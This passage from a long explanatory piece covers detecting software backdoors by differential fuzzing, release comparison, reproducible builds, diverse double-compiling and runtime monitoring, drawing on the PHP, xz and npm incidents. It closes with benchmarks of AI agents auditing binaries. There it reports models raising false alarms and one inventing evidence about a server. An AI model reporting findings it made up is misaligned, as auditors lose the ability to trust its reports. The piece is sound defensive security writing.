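Kokkonis and colleagues compared the backdoored release with the official release before it. The two differ by 1,407 lines in five files, which is a lot to read for every update of every package. While fuzzing the backdoored release, AFL++ produced a username containing the smiley and saved it as a seed.

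Lily then ran the backdoored release on that input. The program made a combination of system calls that none of the inherited seeds had caused, so the first condition held. The old release didn't make that combination on the same input, so the second condition held too. By looking only at changed lines that had run, Lily traced the suspicious calls to seven lines in one file. These lines open a network port, wait for a connection and start a shell. A reviewer who sees them together can reject the release within minutes.

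The reviewer should also discard the seeds from that check. If the smiley stayed in the collection, the next check would include its profile in the baseline.

Checking commits alone would have missed this backdoor, because it was in the archive. In the release check, Lily can also cover a program's dependencies by running the old release with the old versions of its libraries. A backdoor in an updated library then counts as a difference too.

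### The two PHP commits

On March 28, 2021, someone pushed the PHP backdoor to the project's source repository under the name of PHP's founder, Rasmus Lerdorf, and described the commit as a typo fix. According to PHP.Watch's *git.php.net server compromised, move to GitHub, and delayed updates* (2021), the commit added eleven lines to PHP's compression code. These lines checked each web request for a misspelt header and, if the header's text contained a particular word, ran the rest of the text as PHP code.

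Nikita Popov, one of the main maintainers, removed the code a little over five hours later. About seven hours after that, a second commit, this time under Popov's name, put it back. Another maintainer, Levi Morrison, removed it again the same day. Anyone can set the author's name on a commit, so the names were not evidence of who made the changes, but pushing to the repository required a password. Popov (2021) first suspected that someone had broken into the server. PHP.Watch's *Update to recent git.php.net incident* (2021) gives the later explanation that the attacker might have obtained the project's user database.

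The project's notice, *PHP releases on hold* (2021), says the code never reached users. PHP paused its releases for two weeks, moved its main repository to GitHub and required two-factor authentication. The developers also discussed requiring a cryptographic signature on each commit, which would have made it much harder to commit code under another developer's name.

Kokkonis and colleagues replayed the sequence with Lily. It detected the first commit and the commit that restored the backdoor in 80% of runs each, and raised no alarm on the removal in between. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of missing both injections is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. The paper describes the removal as part of the attackers' attempt to hide the backdoor, whereas PHP.Watch attributes it to Popov, but this difference doesn't affect the test.

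### Detection in ten minutes

The main experiment used the ROSARUM benchmark without its router firmware, which has no public development history. Of the 13 remaining programs, three (PHP, ProFTPD and vsFTPd) had backdoors from real attacks. Each check ran 20 times, with four processor cores and ten minutes per run. The releases came from recent versions of the Linux distributions Debian and Ubuntu, with the backdoors added to the newer release of each pair.

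| Program | Detected in runs on the backdoored commit | Detected in runs on backdoored releases |
|---|---|---|
| vsFTPd | 20 of 20 | 60 of 60 |
| sudo | 20 of 20 | 80 of 80 |
| PHP web server | 16 of 20 | 61 of 80 |
| ProFTPD | 14 of 20 | 34 of 80 |
| libpng | 16 of 20 | 31 of 80 |
| libsndfile | 13 of 20 | 32 of 80 |
| All 13 programs | 233 of 260 (90%) | 828 of 1,000 (83%) |

For vsFTPd and ProFTPD, the "commit" was the archive that attackers had distributed. Every backdoored change set off an alarm in at least one of its 20 runs. Longer runs, of up to an hour, raised the detection rate only slightly.

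Kokkonis and colleagues conclude that Lily could have prevented all three real attacks. Someone would have had to run it before users installed the program, and a single run can miss a backdoor. With one run for each attack, the chance of stopping all three would have been 1.0 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%.

The low detection rates for releases of ProFTPD, libpng and libsndfile come largely from old releases for which the projects had only preliminary harnesses. For libpng, detection was 80% in the commit test, which used a more mature harness, and 39% in the release test.

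Across 337 commits that changed code, the fuzzer reached about 32% of the changed lines on average. With modern harnesses, it usually reached nearly all of them. Auditors should therefore test old releases with the newest harness that works, where possible. If a project has no harness, someone has to write one before using Lily.

### Which harmless changes caused alarms

The researchers also ran Lily on 432 harmless commits and 50 harmless pairs of releases, again 20 times each. The next table compares the full tool with versions that use only one of its two conditions.

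| Rule for an alarm | False alarms in 8,640 runs on commits | False alarms in 1,000 runs on releases |
|---|---|---|
| Atypical of the new version | 1,168 (14%) | 199 (20%) |
| Absent from the old version | 902 (10%) | 581 (58%) |
| Both | 17 (0.2%) | 43 (4.3%) |

Looking only for new behaviour works especially badly on releases, because a single release can contain years of legitimate changes. Combining the two rules works well because they tend to fail on different inputs. In the part of PHP that reads stored data, the second rule alone raised 502 false alarms in 720 runs on commits, while the full tool raised none.

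Seven of the 432 harmless commits caused all 17 false alarms. Four large PHP merges, each combining many scattered changes, caused 12 of them. A commit that reorganised memory management in Lua caused three. The other two came from a change to libpng's harness and a ProFTPD commit whose system calls varied from run to run.

On releases, two pairs from libsndfile caused 40 of the 43 false alarms. Lily flagged both in all 20 runs, so rerunning the check would not have cleared them. The other 48 pairs caused three false alarms in 960 runs, or 0.3%. The average of 4.3% is therefore a poor predictor of the false alarm rate for any particular package.

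A legitimate new feature can also meet both conditions. If an update adds a command that starts another program, the inherited seeds might not use it, and the old version doesn't have it. The maintainer then has to confirm that the feature is intended, which is reasonable when a change lets a program start others.

### One backdoor in 10,000 commits

Backdoored commits are probably much rarer than 0.2% of all commits, so even with a false alarm rate of 0.2%, most alarms would be false. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, explains the problem with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because healthy people with a wrong result far outnumber the sick. The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of overlooking how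 rare the disease is.

Suppose that one commit in 10,000 contains a backdoor and that Lily checks each commit once. For 10,000 commits, the expected numbers are:

true detections = 1 × 0.90 = 0.9

false alarms = 9,999 × 0.002 ≈ 20

share of alarms that are real = 0.9 / (0.9 + 20) ≈ 4.3%

So only about one alarm in 23 would be real. The result depends heavily on the assumed base rate, which nobody knows.

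| Backdoored commits | True detections per 10,000 commits | False alarms per 10,000 commits | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 20 | 31% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9 | 20 | 4.3% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.09 | 20 | 0.4% |

PHP gives a rough idea of how rare backdoor commits are. Its repository has gained about 70,800 commits since 2011, and two of them are known to have planted a backdoor, or about one in 35,000. Most projects have no known case.

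If one commit in 10,000 contained a backdoor, Lily's false alarm rate would have to be about 0.009%, some 22 times lower than it was, for half its alarms to be real. Other tools are much further from that rate. *Cutting the Gordian Knot*, by Guo, Liu and colleagues, reports that existing detectors of malicious Python packages wrongly flag 15–30% of legitimate ones, which would mean 1,500 to 3,000 false alarms for every 10,000 harmless packages.

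The workload from Lily is manageable. A project with 100 commits a week takes almost two years to reach 10,000 commits, so it would get a false alarm about every five weeks. If each takes ten minutes to resolve, the maintainers would spend less than four hours on false alarms over those two years. The fuzzing takes about 67 core-hours a week.

Lily's reports help keep each review short. In the tests on backdoored releases, two PHP releases differed by more than two million lines on average, while the average report was 11 lines long. No program's reports averaged more than 12 lines. These figures are for reports of real backdoors, and a false alarm from a large merge may take longer to understand.

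The greater danger is that maintainers stop taking the alarms seriously. Axelsson expected that if most alarms were false, security staff would learn to ignore them all, even if they had time to investigate each one. A maintainer who has dismissed 20 harmless reports may well dismiss the next one without reading it. Requiring a written explanation of the highlighted lines before accepting the commit would help. The maintainer can then treat each alarm as a question about the code without having to suspect the contributor.

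The same assumptions also show what a check without an alarm is worth. Lily misses 10% of the backdoors, so the chance that an unflagged commit contains one is about

(0.0001 × 0.10) / (0.9999 × 0.998) ≈ 0.00001

or one in 100,000. The check has cut the risk by a factor of ten. This holds only if the backdoors resemble those in the benchmark. If a fuzzer can't reach the trigger, as with xz, the absence of an alarm barely lowers the risk.

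Checking releases takes more work. At the rates in the experiment, a distribution that checked 10,000 updates would get about 430 false alarms, and if one update had a backdoor, it would have an 83% chance of detecting it. Two pairs from one library caused nearly all the false alarms in the experiment, so the real number could be much lower or higher. A distribution could start with its most exposed packages, such as network servers.

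### Defending the check itself

Kokkonis and colleagues assessed five ways an attacker might try to evade detection: avoiding the check, keeping the fuzzer away from the backdoor, spreading the backdoor over several changes, making it resemble ordinary behaviour, and contaminating the baseline. They don't rule out that some could succeed, but argue that each takes considerable effort, may fail and increases the risk of exposure.

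The proposed defence against someone switching the check off is to have an independent service run it. The message of the first PHP commit included a standard instruction to skip the automatic tests, so a check that obeyed such instructions would not have run. If the platform that hosts the repository runs Lily, the project's maintainers can't turn it off. The platform can also warn everyone who uses the project, which matters if an attacker controls a maintainer's account.

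Coverage reports, which many projects already produce, show which newly added code the fuzzer doesn't reach. A maintainer can ask the contributor why a block is unreached, or extend the harness to reach it. But average coverage of changed lines is only 32%, so there will often be too much unreached code for a backdoor to stand out. Better harnesses leave less code unreached, which makes the reports more useful as well as improving detection.

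Lily has a hardened mode for contaminated baselines. Before the check, it runs every inherited seed on both versions and removes those whose profiles differ. This removes seeds that trigger a newly added payload, because they behave differently in the two versions. It also removes seeds that use a legitimately changed feature, so that feature may then look atypical.

The researchers tested both modes with 100 triggering inputs in the baseline of each backdoored change. They measured false alarms on the harmless changes.

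| Mode | Detected on commits | Detected on releases | False alarms on commits | False alarms on releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 54% | 46% | 0.2% | 3.5% |
| Hardened | 90% | 84% | 2.5% | 18% |

The hardened mode restored detection to the level of a clean baseline, but its false-alarm rate of 2.5% would mean about 250 false alarms per 10,000 commits instead of 20. The researchers recommend using it on a random sample of commits, so that an attacker can't predict which changes will get the stricter check. Using it on one commit in ten would bring the total to about 43 false alarms per 10,000 commits.

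### Comparing Python packages in use

Jandali, Sheybani and colleagues (2026), in *Preflight*, compare versions from the point of view of a program that uses a package. Their tool finds out which of the package's functions the program calls, and a language model writes a harness for them. Preflight then runs the old and new packages in isolation and records network contacts, file changes, started programs and similar behaviour. If F(P, A) is the set of behaviours that package P shows when used as in program A, the difference between the new version and the old one is

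Δ = F(P_new, A) \ F(P_old, A)

where the backslash means "without". Behaviour that both versions share drops out.

One test of Preflight used a compromised release of LiteLLM, a package for working with language models. When the harness ran the package's proxy server, the new version contacted addresses and started programs that the old one didn't, and Preflight classified it as malicious. Preflight classified the same version as clean when the harness used only the ordinary client functions, because it never reached the affected code. Someone who relies on the clean result has to check again before using the proxy server.

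Jandali and colleagues had no suitable clean version of DurableTask, another compromised package, so they do not claim that its behaviour was new in the compromised release. Preflight classified the package as malicious because it contacted three network addresses, but two of these belonged to the test environment. Comparing it with an older version in the same environment would probably have filtered out both.

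Preflight raised no false alarms on 100 harmless packages. By the rule of three, its false alarm rate could still be as high as 3%, or 300 false alarms in 10,000 harmless packages. A much larger test is needed to show whether it is precise enough for routine use.

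## Triggers that no search can guess, and what can still expose them

Coverage-guided search finds a trigger in steps, so it needs the program to behave a little differently when a guess is partly right. Comparison splitting creates such differences for an ordinary fixed password, but it can't create useful ones when the program checks a cryptographic hash or a digital signature.

### Why a nearly right guess looks wrong

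Legitimate password checks work this way. A hash function turns an input of any length into a number of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. Suppose a system stores only the SHA-256 hash of the right password. When someone types a password, the program hashes it and compares the result with the stored hash.

A good hash function changes about half of its output bits, in no predictable pattern, whenever a single character of the input changes. A guess with eight of nine characters right therefore gives a hash that matches the stored one in about 128 of the 256 bits, as does a guess with no characters right.

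Splitting the comparison into single bytes doesn't solve this. The fuzzer may find a password whose hash begins with the right byte and keep it as a seed. But any change to the password gives a completely new hash, which usually begins with the wrong byte. The fuzzer can't build on its progress, so it has to match all the bytes at once.

| Bytes to match | Tries for a plain comparison, at most | Tries for a hash, on average | Time for the hash at 10,000 tries a second |
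|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 256 | 0.03 seconds |
| 2 | 512 | 65,536 | 7 seconds |
| 4 | 1,024 | 4.3 billion | 5 days |
| 8 | 2,048 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 58 million years |
| 32 | 8,192 | 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ | 4 × 10⁶⁵ years |

Copying the expected value out of the comparison also fails, because that value is a hash. If the fuzzer submits it as the password, the program hashes it again and gets a different value.

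An auditor may still be able to find a short trigger. If theप्रogram contains a fixed hash, the auditor can run guesses through the hash function without starting the program each time. A modern graphics card can try ten billion SHA-256 guesses a second. At that rate, trying every nine-character password of lower-case letters and underscores takes about 13 minutes, and trying every one made from the 95 printable characters takes two years. If the trigger is long and random, this search is hopeless too.

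A digital signature leaves no such opening. The signer uses a private key to sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Software updaters use signatures to accept only the maker's own updates. The program contains only the public key, from which nobody can practically work out the private one. An auditor can understand exactly what the check requires and still be unable to produce an input that passes. Cryptographers have proved a related limit for some trained models.

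### Solving for the input

Symbolic execution calculates an input instead of guessing one. The tool treats the input as an unknown, x, and records every condition that x must meet to reach a particular branch. It then gives the conditions to a solver, a program that looks for a value satisfying all of them. Take a program that does this:

```
y = 3 * x + 7
if y is 52:
    run the hidden code
```

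The condition is 3x + 7 = 52, so the solver returns x = 15. A fuzzer that copies values from comparisons would try x = 52, which does not satisfy the condition. For the planted line in sudo, the tool would record one condition for each of the nine characters, and the solver could recover the trigger from those conditions.

The tool can also write down the conditions for a hash check, but solving them means reversing a hash function that was designed to be as hard to reverse as possible. Solving the conditions for a signature check would mean forging a signature. The solver therefore gets stuck at the same branch as the fuzzer.

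Firmalice, a tool from 2015, uses symbolic execution to look for backdoors in firmware. As Kokkonis and colleagues describe it, an analyst marks an operation that only authenticated users should reach, and the tool searches for inputs that lead there. It can find only backdoors that bypass authentication, and someone has to read the machine code first to find the operation.

Each independent branch can also double the number of paths that symbolic execution has to explore, so 40 branches can give about a trillion paths. An auditor can limit this work by using the solver only on branches that the fuzzer can't get past. If the solver also fails, the auditor still has a short list of conditions to read.

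### The xz backdoor

In 2024 the difficulty arose in practice with liblzma, the library of the compression tool xz, which is part of many Linux systems. One person, Lasse Collin, had long maintained xz as an unpaid hobby.

*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs the attack from public records. Someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a harmless patch in October 2021 and more in the following months. In 2022 other accounts, probably fakes, complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to hand over maintenance. Jia Tan could change the repository directly by the end of that year and published a first release in March 2023.

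In *Wolves in the Repository*, Przymus and Durieux (2025) examined 1,020 commits and 307 mailing-list messages. They found that Jia Tan mostly contributed code in 2022 and did most of the maintenance in 2023, including translations, automatic tests and the build system. All the malicious changes they identified date from 2024. A reviewer who judged those changes by Jia Tan's record would have seen more than two years of useful work.

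Jia Tan also gained influence over the project's fuzzing. In March 2023 they had OSS-Fuzz send them its bug reports. In July they turned off a feature in the fuzzing build that the backdoor later relied on, saying it conflicted with a sanitizer. According to the *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, this change may have been innocuous on its own. Kokkonis and colleagues suggest Jia Tan made it because coverage reports could have drawn attention to code the fuzzer never reached. Leaving the feature on would probably not have exposed the backdoor by itself, because part of the backdoor was missing from the public repository.

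That part was only in the release packages, beginning with version 5.6.0 on February 24, 2024. On some Linux distributions, the SSH server, which handles remote logins, loads liblzma indirectly. On those systems, the backdoor let anyone with a particular private key run commands without logging in. The affected versions had mostly reached pre-release editions of distributions, including the Fedora 40 beta.

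Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, noticed that SSH logins on his Debian systems were using a lot of processor time, and he had also seen errors from a memory-checking tool. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) reports that a login attempt with a nonexistent username took 0.299 seconds before the backdoored update and 0.807 seconds after it. The server refused the attempt with the same message both times, so a conformance test would have passed. Freund traced the delay to liblzma and published his findings on March 29, five weeks after the first backdoored release.

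ROSA's developers left xz out of their benchmark because its backdoor checks a signature against a fixed public key. A fuzzer could not guess a valid signature, so the case would not have tested whether their oracle recognises a triggered backdoor. This is a fair reason, but it means ROSA's results exclude one of the most serious known cases.

### Explaining a check that the fuzzer cannot pass

An auditor can notice a backdoor's trigger check without knowing the input that passes it. The coverage report will show that the check ran many times but the code behind it never ran. The auditor then has to find out why the program needs this check and who can pass it.

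A compression library may calculate hashes to detect damaged files, but it has no obvious reason to check who signed a message. A software updater does have a reason, and its maker can sign a harmless test update so that the auditor can watch the code behind the check run. If nobody can say who holds the private key, the auditor has good reason to reject the program, even without knowing what the hidden code does.

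The auditor can also force the branch by using a debugger or an altered test copy to make the check succeed on any input, then record the system calls that follow. This should be done on an isolated machine because the payload may be destructive. If forcing the check opens a session, that doesn't prove there is a backdoor, because forcing a legitimate password check would do the same. A harmless result is only weak evidence that the code is safe, since the payload may need data that only a genuine trigger would carry.

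Both methods require the auditor to have the suspicious code, which for xz meant working from the release package.

### Comparing the release with the repository

The most direct check is to unpack the release and compare every file with the same version in the repository. For xz, this would have turned up the malicious file, but also many legitimate ones, because packaging tools routinely add generated files to a release. Przymus and Durieux describe such differences as normal.

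To remove the harmless differences, the auditor can regenerate the release from the tagged version in the repository, using the project's own packaging steps and the same tool versions, and compare the result with the published archive. Any remaining differences need an explanation. Many generated files are copies from standard tools, so the auditor can also compare them with the originals. The malicious file in xz was an altered copy of this kind.

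Another option is to ignore the archive and build from the repository. Arch Linux began building its xz package this way on the day Freund alerted Debian. This method would not have helped against the PHP backdoor, which was in the repository. The xz repository also held much of the malicious material, in files that were supposed to be test data. Freund noticed that no test in version 5.6.0 used them. An auditor should therefore ask what unused data files are for, as well as unused code.

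Checking the signature on the xz release would not have exposed the backdoor, because Jia Tan, unlike the vsFTPd attacker, was an authorised maintainer and the signature was genuine. *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026) proposes requiring two of three signatures, for instance from the maintainer, a distribution and a community auditor. This would add little unless the second signer compared the release with the repository instead of approving it on trust.

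### Rebuilding the binary

An attacker who controls the machine that compiles a program can add a backdoor to the binary even if the source is clean. Anyone can inspect the source of free software, but almost all users receive it already compiled (Reproducible Builds, 2026).

A build is reproducible if everyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets exactly the same file, down to the last bit. The check then has three steps:

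1. The distribution publishes the binary, its source, and the exact versions of the compiler and libraries it used.
2. An independent party installs those versions on its own machine and compiles the source.
3. It compares the two binaries, usually by their hashes.

If they match, an attacker would have had to tamper with both machines in the same way. More rebuilders make this harder.

A mismatch is often harmless. If a program stores the time it was compiled, two builds made a second apart will differ. Developers can fix this by storing the date of the last source change instead. The order in which a computer lists files or the name of the build directory can also cause differences.

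Distributions have made a lot of progress, although their figures come from different tests and aren't directly comparable. In *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale? Yes.* (2025), Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann rebuilt 709,816 packages from versions of the Nix collection from 2017 to 2023. Between 69% and 91% matched, depending on the version, and the share tended to rise over time. Fedora's developers put their share at about 90% in 2025 and set a target of at least 99%.

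Debian has gone further and no longer lets non-reproducible packages enter the branch from which it will make version 14, according to *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing* (Borisov, 2026). Reproducible Builds reported in February 2026 that a separate service tries to rebuild Debian's official packages. In June, Reproducible Builds described a demonstration of how users can configure Debian to install only reproducible packages.

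A rule like Debian's makes each mismatch more informative. If 10% of 30,000 packages don't match, an auditor has 3,000 mismatches to explain and could easily miss a malicious one. A new mismatch is worth investigating when nearly all packages match.

Rebuilding can't detect a backdoor that is already in the source. Everyone who compiled the backdoored xz archive the same way could have got the same backdoored binary, so Kokkonis and colleagues recommend combining reproducible builds with a comparison of behaviour, such as Lily's.

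### Valid records for malicious packages

Few users rebuild their software, so many package services offer a provenance record instead. This is a signed statement of which repository, build service and build instructions produced a package. In 2026 attackers repeatedly published malicious packages with valid records.

The largest of these incidents began on May 11 with TanStack, a set of web development packages on the npm package service. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that the attackers published 84 malicious versions in six minutes. The malware stole login credentials and spread to more than 170 packages. It needed no secret trigger, but an attacker could have distributed a backdoor the same way.

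The attackers ran their own code inside TanStack's legitimate build process and used its identity to publish. SLSA (2026), a project that defines security levels for builds, concluded that "a signed artifact is not necessarily a trustworthy one". The records correctly named the repository, the build service and the instructions, but they couldn't show that the build had run only the code its developers intended.

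Npm's records meet SLSA's second level, which requires a hosted build service and authenticated records. The third level also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and prevent them from accessing signing credentials. According to SLSA, a service that met these requirements would have prevented this attack. Such a service would not have stopped someone like Jia Tan, who could have published malicious source through a perfectly isolated build.

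Two other checks could have exposed the TanStack packages. Both build runs that published them failed, so an alert for packages published by failed runs could have caught them within minutes. Where a build was reproducible, an independent rebuild could also have exposed the tampering, because it would have avoided the compromised build process and produced a clean package that differed from the published one.

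In July, Ose and Steindler's *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions* (2026) described changes that GitHub had made to hinder such attacks. In August, attackers published ten malicious versions of a code-generation package, all with valid provenance, according to Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026). Mascellino's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (2026) reported another compromised package with a valid provenance record in September. An auditor can use a provenance record to find the right source and build instructions, but still has to examine them.

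### A backdoor in the compiler

A malicious compiler can put a backdoor in a program even if an auditor has read all its source and found it clean. Ten people who independently rebuild the program with that compiler can all produce the same backdoored binary.

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described this problem in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He imagined a compiler that adds a backdoor whenever it compiles the Unix login program. Reading the compiler's source would expose that. But people usually compile a new version of a compiler with an older one, so Thompson's compiler also recognises its own source and adds the code for both steps to the new compiler. After that, the source of both programs can be clean, while every new binary of either still contains the hidden code.

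Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code can protect someone who relies on untrusted tools. Reading the compiler's machine code could reveal a backdoor, but a modern compiler is enormous, and the disassembler might be compromised too.

David A. Wheeler developed a response called diverse double-compiling, first in a 2005 paper and then in his 2009 dissertation. It checks a suspect compiler binary A, whose published source is s, using a second compiler T of different origin. The notation c(s, T) means the binary produced by compiling s with T.

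1. Compile s with A. The result should be A again, so c(s, A) = A. This confirms that the build is reproducible and that the auditor has the right source and settings.
2. Compile s with T to get X₁ = c(s, T). X₁ won't be identical to A, because two compilers translate the same source into different machine instructions. But it should do the same things, since both came from s.
3. Compile s again, this time with X₁, to get X₂ = c(s, X₁).
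4. Compare X₂ with A, bit for bit.

If A is honest, X₁ and A are two versions of the same compiler. They run different instructions internally, but given the same source they must produce the same output. Therefore

X₂ = c(s, X₁) = c(s, A) = A

Suppose that A contains Thompson's hidden addition. A passes step 1 because it copies the addition into the new binary. But T doesn't contain the addition, so X₁ doesn't either, and X₁ doesn't insert it into X₂. The comparison in step 4 then fails.

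T can have faults and even backdoors, as long as it translates s correctly and adds nothing that would make X₂ match a malicious A. To defeat the test, an attacker would have to compromise both compilers in a coordinated way, and the auditor can repeat the test with a third compiler. The operating system and the program that compares the files must also be trustworthy, so the auditor should use a separate machine for these steps.

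Wheeler proved that the method works under stated assumptions and demonstrated it on four compilers. One was a small Lisp compiler with planted self-copying code, which the test detected. Another was GCC, the large compiler used to build much of Linux. In his earlier test on the Tiny C Compiler, ordinary bugs at first prevented a match, so a mismatch needs investigation before anyone accuses the developers.

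If X₂ and A are identical, A corresponds to s. If s contains a backdoor, both binaries will contain it and still be identical. Someone still has to read the source, but can now rely on the compiler binary to match what they read.

### Monitoring the running program

Monitoring a program in use may catch an attack that no test could trigger, because the person who planted the backdoor has the key. It may also reveal a side effect before anyone uses the backdoor, such as the slow logins that led to the discovery of the xz backdoor.

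An auditor can look for such side effects systematically by measuring running time, processor use and network connections before and after each update. Suppose login times normally vary with a standard deviation of 0.05 seconds. The extra half second in xz is ten times as large and would stand out in a single measurement. A backdoor that added only 0.005 seconds would need many more. With n logins on each version, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

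0.05 × √(2/n)

The added 0.005 seconds is three times this error when n is 1,800. An automated test can do that many logins in less than an hour. Updates often change running times for legitimate reasons, so an auditor can use a difference to decide where to look, but not as proof of a backdoor.

Testers should take the measurements on a system set up the way users run it. Freund found that the xz slowdown at first disappeared when he started the SSH server differently, apparently because the backdoor was designed to hinder analysis.

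To catch a backdoor in use, a monitor needs a rule about what the program may do. For example, an SSH server should start a command for a remote user only after a recorded successful login. The monitor should keep its own records on another machine, since an attacker with root access can alter local ones. It raises the alarm only after the attack has begun, so the operator also needs a way to disconnect the server quickly.

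Operators can reduce the danger in advance by limiting what each program loads and may do. On February 29, 2024, a developer proposed that libsystemd, through which some SSH servers loaded liblzma, stop linking to liblzma. The project accepted the change on March 5, more than three weeks before Freund's discovery. The change was part of a series intended only to reduce the library's dependencies, but it would apparently have defeated the attack once distributions adopted it.

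## Reading the code with static tools and AI agents

Fuzzing shows what a program does on the inputs it receives. A reader can also examine code that no input has reached. Nobody without the private key could trigger the xz backdoor, for example, but the signature check and the code behind it were in the released files. But reading code takes a long time, and a reader can misjudge what the code would do, so researchers have tried to automate the reading, first with static analysis and more recently with AI agents.

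### Three tools from 2015 and 2017

Kokkonis and colleagues describe three older tools that look for backdoors in binaries without running them. All three leave part of the reading to an analyst.

| Tool | What it looks for | What the analyst has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Firmalice (2015) | Inputs that reach a privileged operation without a login | Find and mark that operation in the machine code |
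| Stringer (2017) | Fixed strings that may be part of a trigger | Find out how the program uses each string |
| HumIDIFy (2017) | Features that don't fit the program's apparent purpose | Write a profile of normal features and inspect every deviation |

Before symbolic execution, Firmalice discards the instructions that can't affect whether the marked operation runs, so it doesn't have to analyse the whole program.

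HumIDIFy uses a machine-learning model to recognise which common protocol a program implements, such as the web protocol HTTP. It then compares the program with an expert's profile for that protocol. For a web server, the profile might allow reading and writing files and accepting only one type of network connection. The comparison could expose a web server that secretly listens for other packets, as Tenda's did, but not a fixed password, because checking passwords is a normal feature.

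By 2025 only Stringer was still available and working, so Kokkonis and colleagues compared it with their own tool, ROSA, on the 17 backdoors in their benchmark. Stringer found part of the trigger in four of them, while ROSA found each of the 17 in at least some of its runs. Stringer was 1,928 times faster on average, but it left an analyst with 308 strings to inspect per program, against ROSA's seven inputs. Inspecting 308 strings at two minutes each would take about ten hours, and a string probably takes longer than an input because the analyst has to find it in the machine code.

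| Program | Stringer's result | Strings to inspect | ROSA's failed runs out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| libpng | found in 4 seconds | 9 | 2 |
| libsndfile | found in 5 seconds | 8 | 3 |
| ProFTPD | found in 7 seconds | 314 | 4 |
| PHP web server | found in 6 minutes | 573 | 1 |
| sudo | missed | 137 | 0 |
| vsFTPd | missed | 117 | 0 |
| D-Link web server | missed | 113 | 0 |

Stringer found four backdoors, and ROSA missed each of them in at least one run. The sample is small, but it suggests that the methods have different weaknesses. Since Stringer usually needs only seconds, an auditor could run it first and add the strings it finds to the fuzzer's dictionary. The fuzzer would then try those strings, so nobody would have to inspect them all.

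Stringer missed "let_me_in" even though the password is a fixed string in the program. The tool ranks strings by rules about how triggers usually look and how programs use them, and many backdoors don't fit those rules.

### Agents with a decompiler

An AI agent is a language model that can run tools, examine the results and choose its next step. In February 2026 the company Quesma published BinaryAudit, a benchmark that tests whether agents can find backdoors in binaries. Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) explain in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries* that they built it by planting backdoors in four open-source network programs: the web server lighttpd, the remote-login server Dropbear, the load balancer Sozu, and dnsmasq, which assigns addresses to the devices on a network.

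The agents received the compiled programs without source code or debugging information. They could use Ghidra and Radare2, free tools that disassemble a binary and can also decompile it into approximate source code. In most tasks, an agent had to decide whether a program contained a backdoor and give the address of the function where it was located. Grabowski and colleagues did not try hard to hide the backdoors and thought a skilled human could find them fairly easily.

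Claude Opus 4.6, the best model at the time, solved 49% of the detection tasks. On clean binaries, the models falsely reported problems 28% of the time. At that rate, an auditor checking a router with 200 clean programs would get 56 false reports. Grabowski and colleagues want a rate below 0.001% for practical use, because almost all software is clean.

Claude Opus 4.5 found the backdoor in lighttpd within five minutes. It first searched the program's readable text for suspicious words, without success. It then listed the system functions that each of the server's libraries uses and noticed one that runs shell commands. The agent traced this function to its caller, whose name referred to a "debug header", and decompiled the caller. The code took a command from an undocumented field in a web request, ran it and sent back the output. Finally, the agent checked that the server called this code.

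In one dnsmasq task, seven lines of planted code ran any command that arrived in an undocumented field of a network packet. Claude Opus 4.6 found the right function and saw that it started a shell. Because the real dnsmasq can run a script when it assigns an address, the agent assumed the code was part of that feature. It never checked where the command came from and did not return to the function.

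Agents also invented evidence. Gemini 3 Pro reported that one server would execute the text given as its data retention period. The server's source code reads that value as a number and never executes it.

Some models had lower false alarm rates. Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 49% with a false alarm rate of 17%, and GPT-5.2-Codex, at a very high effort setting, at 46% with no false alarms. The GPT-5.2-Codex result is more useful to an auditor, but the benchmark has only 33 tasks, and only some of them use clean binaries. Even after 99 runs on clean binaries with no false alarms, the true rate could still be 3%, by the rule of three.

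Quesma's *BinaryAudit / gpt-5.3-codex-xhigh* shows that GPT-5.3-Codex found the benchmark's basic dnsmasq backdoor in every run, at an average cost of 44 cents. Quesma's *Tasks / sozu-backdoor-detect-negative2* shows that on a clean copy of Sozu, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 failed every time, while eleven other models were right every time. Running the same model again may repeat its mistake, so a second opinion should come from a different model.

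### Hidden behaviour in private programs

More recent models have been tested on SRE-Bench, a harder benchmark that Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues introduced in August 2026 in *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*. BinaryAudit uses well-known programs, so their source code may have been in a model's training data. For SRE-Bench, experts spent more than 5,000 hours writing 19 new programs, which they keep private. The programs average about 17,000 lines. The experts compiled them in various ways into 262 binaries, about half of them protected against analysis, and set six tasks for each binary.

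A comparison within the benchmark shows why the secrecy matters. GPT-5.6 Sol fully solved a slightly altered version of a public compression program in ten minutes for about $2, but needed 95 minutes and $31 for a new compression program.

The four games in SRE-Bench pose a problem much like finding backdoors, although SRE-Bench isn't a backdoor benchmark. Each game contains six hidden behaviours that never occur in normal play and don't appear in the manual. An agent has to work out their triggers from the binary and submit a sequence of player actions, which a checker then replays. The agent gets no credit for a convincing description if the actions don't work. The task is easier than an audit in one respect, because the agent knows there is something to find.

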